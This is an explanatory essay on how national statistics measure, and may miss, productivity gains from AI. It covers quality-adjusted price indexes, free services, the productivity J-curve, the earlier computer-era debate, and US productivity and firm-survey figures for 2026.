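Statisticians start with what people spent on a product and divide it by a price index, which is 1 in a chosen starting year and rises or falls with prices:

$$\text{real output} = \frac{\text{spending}}{\text{price index}}$$

Suppose a translation agency sells 1,000 translations a year at $100 each, and its staff work 2,000 hours. It then buys an AI tool that catches mistakes. The staff still produce 1,000 translations in 2,000 hours, but each one is 10% better, meaning customers would pay 10% more for it.

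| | Spending | Price index | Real output | Real output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | $100,000 | 1.00 | $100,000 | $50 |
| Price stays at $100, no quality adjustment | $100,000 | 1.00 | $100,000 | $50 |
| Price stays at $100, with quality adjustment | $100,000 | 0.91 | $110,000 | $55 |
| Price rises to $110, no quality adjustment | $110,000 | 1.10 | $100,000 | $50 |
| Price rises to $110, with quality adjustment | $110,000 | 1.00 | $110,000 | $55 |

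If a $100 translation becomes 10% better and its price stays the same, statisticians who adjust for quality treat the price as having fallen to $90.91. Without that adjustment, they record no gain if the agency keeps its price, and only inflation if it raises the price to charge for the improvement.

Pure time savings don't need this adjustment. If the staff finish the same 1,000 translations in 1,800 hours and the agency records the shorter hours, measured output per hour rises by 11% without anyone having to judge quality. The index is therefore a problem mainly for measuring gains in quality.

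To adjust for quality, statisticians usually follow the price of one identical product over time, or estimate what each feature of a product is worth. If laptops with extra memory sell for $40 more than otherwise identical ones, a new model that has the memory at the old price counts as $40 cheaper. Coyle and Poquiz point out that this works best for goods such as cars, whose features are stable and easy to observe. It is harder to do for services such as tax advice, because accountants don't list an error rate with the advice they sell. Personalised prices add another difficulty. If an airline sets each fare from the customer's browsing history, there may be no consistent price to follow.

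New products also cause measurement errors. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, note that mobile phones entered the US consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their price had already fallen by around 80%. When an old product disappears, statisticians often assume that its replacement's price moved like the prices of the products that survived. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2019), in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, tested this assumption on US businesses from 1983 to 2013. If newcomers offer better value than statisticians assume, older businesses should lose customers to them, and the size of that loss can be used to estimate the missing growth. The estimate was about half a percentage point a year, mostly from hotels and restaurants.

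### Gains that go missing and gains that lose their label

Coyle and Poquiz describe several other gaps in the national accounts. Some gains are missing from the figures, and others are counted but can't be traced to AI.

Public services such as deciding benefit claims usually have no market price, so statisticians often value them by what they cost to provide. Suppose an office spends $5 million a year on staff and decides 50,000 claims. If an AI assistant helps it decide 55,000 at the same cost, its recorded output is still $5 million. If it instead cuts its staff by a tenth and decides the same 50,000 claims, its recorded output falls by 10%. The main US productivity figure avoids this problem by leaving these services out, so any time that AI saves American civil servants has no effect on it. The figure covers about three quarters of GDP (Syverson, 2016, *Challenges to Mismeasurement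 Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*).

National statistics can miss the benefit of using a free AI tool, such as planning a holiday with ChatGPT, because there is no transaction to record. In May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid plan and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so the great majority paid nothing. Coyle and Poquiz list possible remedies, such as counting the cost of providing the service as consumption, using the price of the paid version, or asking people what they would accept to give the tool up. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) describes a measure called GDP-B, which tries to count the benefit people get from a product instead of what they spend on it. When an employee uses a free chatbot at work, a faster report can still raise the employer's output or reduce its hours, but the statistics don't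 link that gain to the tool.

**Some work moves into the home.** If a million people who each paid $200 for help with their tax returns do them with a chatbot instead, the returns still get filed, but recorded output falls by $200 million. Coyle and Poquiz expect similar effects in medical and legal advice, and warn that both GDP and productivity growth could slow as a result. The effect on productivity is less certain, because the tax preparers' hours also drop out of the figures. Output per hour falls only if they produced more per hour than the average worker, and many of them would presumably find other work.

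When AI improves what one business sells to another, GDP may capture the gain even if statisticians miss the improvement itself. GDP counts only final products, since counting both flour and bread would count the flour twice. If a law firm uses AI to write better contracts for a carmaker at the same price, statisticians will probably miss the improvement in the law firm's output. But if the contracts save the carmaker money, it makes the same cars with fewer resources, and the gain appears in the car industry. Byrne and colleagues make the same argument about computer chips. Official prices greatly understated how much chips improved, but this had little effect on measured national productivity. The argument also applies to better internal reports. If they help the company sell more or spend less, the gain eventually reaches GDP, and if they do neither, it's unclear what they were worth.

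When a company buys software to keep, statisticians count the purchase as investment, which is part of GDP, but when it rents AI through the cloud by the month, they count the payments as a running cost and subtract them from the company's contribution to GDP. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is Software Eating the World?* that some of this cloud spending builds something lasting, such as a model adapted to the company's own data, and that statisticians should treat it as investment. They also think official price indexes fall too slowly because they miss improvements in what AI models can do.

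When AI raises productivity by changing how a firm works, national statistics may not show that AI was the cause. The airline Qantas, for example, has used AI to plan routes that burn less fuel. This kind of saving would appear in total factor productivity (TFP), the growth in output left after accounting for growth in labour and capital. Because TFP is a remainder, economists can't tell from it what caused the growth. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI with the steam engine. A statistician tracking purchases would have seen more engines and more cotton, but would have needed a count of factories to see how production had changed.

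In her *Review of “Making AI Count”*, the economist Carol Corrado (2025) accepts that official statistics lag, but argues that TFP will capture cost savings from AI as it did for earlier technologies. That seems right for the fuel, since Qantas flies the same passengers with less of it. It's less convincing for shorter waits or fewer mistakes that customers get without paying more, because whether TFP captures those depends on the price index.

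Corrado also cites an estimate that making and using software accounted for about half of US labour productivity growth from 2017 to 2024, and takes it as a sign that AI has already had a very large effect. The estimate shows that existing data can capture a large technological change. But it covers all software, and most of the period was before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

### What statisticians could collect instead

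Coyle and Poquiz want statistics on tasks and outcomes to supplement existing ones. Statisticians currently classify workers by occupation. If a newspaper lets AI draft routine articles and keeps a smaller team of editors to check them, statisticians will record fewer journalists but miss that those who remain now do a different job. Labour-force surveys would reveal the change if they asked which tasks people do, for how long and with what technology. To measure processes, Coyle and Poquiz suggest using data from companies on how long it takes to produce something.

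They also want to know which AI services companies buy. Existing surveys usually ask only whether a company uses AI, and in two British surveys, for 2023 and 2024, about a fifth of companies said they were using or testing it. A company with one chatbot subscription would give the same answer as one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI. The 2025 edition of the international standard for national accounts makes AI a separate type of software, but Corrado thinks this is close to useless now that companies build AI into older products such as Microsoft Office. Corrado would add statistics on business functions, such as marketing or transport, to show which parts of companies are changing.

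An outcome measure for a hospital might count correct diagnoses instead of appointments, so it would capture the gain from an AI tool that finds more cancers at the same cost. But patients' health also depends on many things the hospital doesn't control.

For private services, Coyle and Poquiz suggest that customer ratings and performance tests could help adjust prices for quality. But ratings can conflict with other measures of quality, such as repeat contacts, as happened when Alibaba let an AI answer customers directly.

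Surveys about tasks also need careful wording. Developers in METR's study badly misjudged how AI had changed their speed, so it's safer to ask people how long a task took than how much time AI saved them. Time-use surveys collect this kind of information, but Coyle and Poquiz note that they are infrequent and coarse.

### The earlier argument about computers

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked in the *New York Times Book Review* that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US labour productivity growth later rose from 1.5% a year in 1974–1994 to 2.8% in 1995–2004, then fell to 1.3% in 2005–2015, as smartphones and social networks spread. Several economists argued that the slowdown was partly an illusion, because people were spending hours a day on products that cost them very little.

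Measurement errors can explain the slowdown after 2005 only if they grew. If statisticians missed half a point of growth every year, true growth was 3.3% before 2005 and 1.8% afterwards, still a slowdown of 1.5 points. Aghion and colleagues found that the missing growth did not increase much after 2005, so their estimate is good evidence that official figures understate growth but poor evidence that the slowdown was not real.

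Byrne and colleagues reached a similar result by correcting the figures directly. They put the slowdown in the business sector at more than 1.75 percentage points a year, and calculated that without it business output would have been $3 trillion, or 24%, higher by 2015. More accurate price data for computers, software and communications equipment raised growth both before and after 2004. They raised it more before 2004, when the United States made much more of this equipment at home, so the corrections made the slowdown slightly larger. Better internet access and online shopping added only about 0.05 points a year more after 2004 than before. The slowdown also affected industries whose output is fairly easy to measure, such as manufacturing and retail.

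Byrne and colleagues classed the benefit consumers get from free services as something consumers produce with their own time, like the pleasure of playing football with their children. GDP has never included benefits of this kind.

Syverson tested the idea in four other ways. Syverson (2017), the published version, puts the output lost to the slowdown at $3 trillion or more a year. The 2016 working paper used a cautious $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 for every American. Syverson therefore asked whether each person was getting that much more unrecorded value than in 2004.

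- The slowdown hit more than two dozen other rich countries at about the same time, and it was no larger where digital technology made up more of the economy.
- The largest estimate of what the internet was worth to its users came to less than a third of the missing output, even with generous assumptions about the value of their time.
- To explain the whole gap, true productivity in the industries that make and service digital technology would have to have risen by 363% in 11 years.
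- If companies were paying staff to make things they gave away, national income should exceed recorded output. It did, by an average of 0.4% of GDP a year after 2004. But this began in 1998, during the productivity boom, and it came from unusually high profits while labour income fell.

Syverson doesn't regard any of these tests as decisive alone, but together they leave little room for measurement error as the main cause.

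The result may not apply to AI. The earlier explanation required measurement errors to grow, which they didn't, but Coyle and Poquiz expect them to grow this time. The free products in that debate also mostly changed people's leisure, whereas many of the gains from AI occur at work. Syverson's method of asking how large the unmeasured gains are still applies. In the Korean survey, working time fell by 1.4% across all workers. If all of that became leisure on the job, and it built up over the two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, figures based on paid hours would have missed just over half a percentage point of growth a year. That is similar to Aghion and colleagues' estimate for new products, so it isn't trivial, but it relies on people's own estimates of their time.

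### Four explanations for AI

AI produces large productivity gains in many experiments, but national figures show small gains or none. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which productivity gains usually ranged from 20% to 60% in controlled studies and from 15% to 30% in most workplace experiments. Official figures over the next few years will look different depending on whether statisticians are missing the gains or the gains are late, small or worth little.

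| Explanation | Official productivity growth | Other evidence to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured gains | Changes little until statisticians change their methods | Fewer errors, shorter waits and easier work, at unchanged prices and paid hours |
| Slow reorganisation of firms | Flat or lower at first, then unusually fast | Heavy spending on training and redesign, and early reorganisers pulling ahead |
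| Small average time savings | Rises slowly, in step with the hours people use AI | Short weekly use and modest savings in time records |
| Gains on tasks of little value | Hardly rises, even when use and speed rise a lot | People drop the new tasks when these cost them a little time or money |

The second row shows what economists call the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity growth is too low while a firm invests in new ways of working and too high when that investment raises output. Suppose a firm of 100 people normally makes 100 units a year and assigns five of them to redesign its procedures around AI. It makes 95 units in the same total hours, so its measured productivity falls by 5%, even though it has also produced new procedures worth perhaps five units. The next year all 100 people work in production and make 106 units. Measured growth is 11.6%, but it would be 6%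 if the previous year's output had included the procedures.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, estimated that including such investments for computers and software made US TFP 15.9% higher than the official level at the end of 2017. In the 2018 working paper, the gap was 11.3% at the end of 2004. Official TFP growth between those dates was therefore about 0.3 percentage points a year too low, while Byrne and colleagues estimated that TFP growth fell by about 1.25 points after 2004. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI's effect was small at the time but growing.

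This explanation is hard to disprove, because both weak productivity growth in 2026 and a boom in 2035 would fit it. In a chart that Brynjolfsson and Li reproduce, the understatement is greatest about five to ten years after firms adopt AI and ends after about fifteen. The explanation is easier to test within an industry, where the firms that redesigned their work first should improve first.

The third row is a matter of arithmetic. If AI makes people 25% faster at a task, the task takes 20% less time. If such tasks fill 6% of the working week, the saving is 1.2% of the week. So a 25% gain in an experiment can be consistent with a gain of about 1% for the economy, spread over the years people take to adopt the tool. The Danish and Korean surveys, in which users saved about 3% and 4% of their working time, are in line with this.

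Tasks of little value include the Cadillac tasks that people take on only because AI has made them almost effortless, and work whose benefits cancel out. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) note in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* that two of the most profitable early uses of AI were automated trading and targeting online advertisements, where much of what one firm gains another loses. Similarly, better proposals on Freelancer.com helped applicants compete with one another without helping employers choose.

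More than one explanation can be true at once. In *AI and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2018), Brynjolfsson and colleagues judged slow reorganisation to be probably the most important. They were writing before generative AI reached offices, so they didn't consider small time savings from chatbots as an explanation.

### The figures for 2026

US productivity growth is strong. According to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, while hours worked didn't change. That is the rise a full year at that pace would produce, and the actual rise over the three months was about 1.2%. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019 and an average of 2.2% since 1947.

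Recent growth is therefore higher than in the 2010s and close to the long-run average, and the faster period began about three years before ChatGPT. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. They also note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

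One quarter is a weak basis for changing that conclusion. BLS first estimated third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6%, then raised it to 4.9% within about a month. It also raised growth over the year from 2.1% to 2.4%, and revised manufacturing from a small rise in the quarter to a 0.5% fall. An AI effect of a few tenths of a point a year would be no larger than these revisions.

The information sector, which includes software companies, is more promising. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity there has grown much faster than usual since the arrival of generative AI, and much faster than in the whole economy. Software developers are heavy users of AI, so one would expect the first gains there. But the sector also sells AI, and the firms that make AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software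 industry's output, according to Carollo and colleagues. Sales per hour at such a firm can rise because its AI model is popular, even if AI hasn't made its own staff faster. The official classification adds to the problem because, as Corrado complains, it still groups software producers with newspaper and book publishers.

### Firms, hours and pay

Data from individual firms avoid some of these problems, because researchers can compare firms that use AI a lot with firms that don't. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. A manager who worked 50%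 faster during that time would save 45 minutes, or just under 2% of a 40-hour week, which fits the idea that average time savings are small.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a point a year, with output rising by 0.8% and employment falling by 0.7%. Employees expected employment at their firms to rise by 0.5%. Executives might not notice small time savings by staff, especially if the staff spend that time resting, so reports of "no effect" may partly mean that no effect showed up in the accounts.

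Executives seem to speak differently to investors than they did in the survey. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) finds that firms increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity improvements on earnings calls, even though the effect isn't clear in national data. Firms have a reason to sound confident about AI on those calls, but the gains may also have grown since the executives answered the survey.

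*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) studied large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and found that those with deeper AI adoption did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. The gains may not have arrived yet. Outside the technology sector, firms with less productive staff may also have been more eager to try AI, which would hide a real benefit.

Revenue per employee is a poor measure of productivity because it isn't adjusted for the firm's own prices. Suppose AI lets consultants finish projects in half the time, and competition forces their firm to halve its fees. Each consultant completes twice as many projects for the same revenue, so a researcher using revenue per employee would find no gain. National statisticians would find it, as long as their price index reflected the lower fees. Revenue per employee can also overstate productivity. A firm that replaces its support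 staff with an outside contractor raises its revenue per employee without producing anything more.

Pay and hours are easier to measure, but they don't distinguish well between the four explanations. The Danish records, which showed no sizeable change in chatbot users' pay or hours, are consistent with all of them. Gains that went to profits would not appear in pay records. In the United States, BLS reports that workers received 52.7% of output as compensation in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, while nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose by 18.7% in a year. But many other things affect profits, and testing whether AI raised them would require linking each firm's AI spending to its prices, output and payroll. Coyle and Poquiz note that statistical agencies don't yet collect the spending data.
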